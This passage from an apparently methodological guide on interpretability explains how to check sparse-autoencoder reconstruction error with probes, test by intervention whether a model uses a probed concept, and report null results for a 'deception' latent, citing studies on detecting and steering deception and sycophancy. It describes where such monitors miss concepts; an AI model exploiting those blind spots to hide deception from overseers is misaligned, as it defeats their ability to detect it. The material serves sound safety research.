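w · x = w · x̂ + w · (x − x̂)

If the score is 3.0 and the reconstruction contributes 0.4, the other 2.6 comes from the reconstruction error. No latent, active or inactive, accounts for that part. However, the reconstruction might contain the concept along another direction, so the researcher should also train a new probe on the reconstructions alone.

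Smith and colleagues compared probes for harmful intent on the original activations with probes on Gemma Scope's reconstructions. With the reconstructions, AUROC was only 0.002 lower on test data like the training data, but 0.048 lower on new datasets. The SAE had discarded some useful information, and testing only on data like the training data would hardly have shown the loss.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used a linear map to predict each SAE error vector from the activation vector in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Depending on the SAE, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. It would have explained almost none if the error were random noise. Shrinkage would also make the error predictable, because each reconstruction would fall short by a similar fraction, but they found that shrinkage wasn't the main reason.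 They infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large sets of directions.

New SAEs trained on the predictable part of the error had latents that were easier to interpret than those of SAEs trained on the rest. This fits the idea that the predictable part contains concepts for which the original dictionary had no latent. A bigger dictionary would recover some of them, but larger SAEs poorly reconstructed mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the trend suggests that about 19% of the variance would remain unexplained however many latents the SAE had.

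If a probe also finds no sign of the concept in the SAE's reconstruction error, the SAE is less likely to have discarded the concept. The probe could still miss a concept that isn't stored along a single direction.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

If the dense probe does find the concept, the last check is an intervention, because activations can contain information the model doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of information left over from earlier processing. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes predicted a property well above chance even though it varied at random and was useless for the model's task. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) points out that an accurate probe doesn't even show that the model learned the representation in training.

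*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) attributes to Elazar and colleagues a method that removes the probe's direction from the activations and measures how much the model's performance changes. Repeating this with a random direction shows how much of the change comes merely from damaging the activations.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked SAE latents by how closely they matched a probe, and separately by how strongly they influenced the model's output according to gradients. Ablating latents that ranked highly on both lists changed the output much more often than ablating the same number of random latents, or of latents that only matched the probe. Many of the latents that a probe relies on may therefore have little effect on what the model does.

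*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews some studies concluding that probes can identify information the model uses, and others finding that they don't always do so.

An intervention can fail even when the model uses the concept, because the researcher may have changed the wrong direction. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared directions from logistic regression with directions made by subtracting the average honest activation from the average deceptive one. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception, while the difference between averages was better at changing the model's behaviour. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs, the pattern was reversed. The best layer for steering was sometimes much earlier than the best layer for detection. Trying both kinds of direction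 at several layers is therefore worthwhile before concluding that the model doesn't use the concept.

The researcher's question determines what an intervention can rule out. If the question is whether the model represents deception at all, even information the model doesn't use counts as evidence that it does. A representation that doesn't affect the model's answer is much less important if the question is whether the model is deceiving someone, because the model might just be reading a story about a liar.

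### Reporting a null result

An inactive latent is far too little evidence for the statement "The model showed no internal signs of deception." A better report would name the latent, give the number of independent inputs and the latent's recall on similar inputs, and state how common the concept could still be. For the latent with a recall of 0.5, it might read: "Latent 812 was inactive in all 300 independent conversations, but it fires in only about half of similar conversations known to contain deception. Up to about 2% of conversations like these could therefore still be deceptive (95% upper limit, taking recall as 0.5)."
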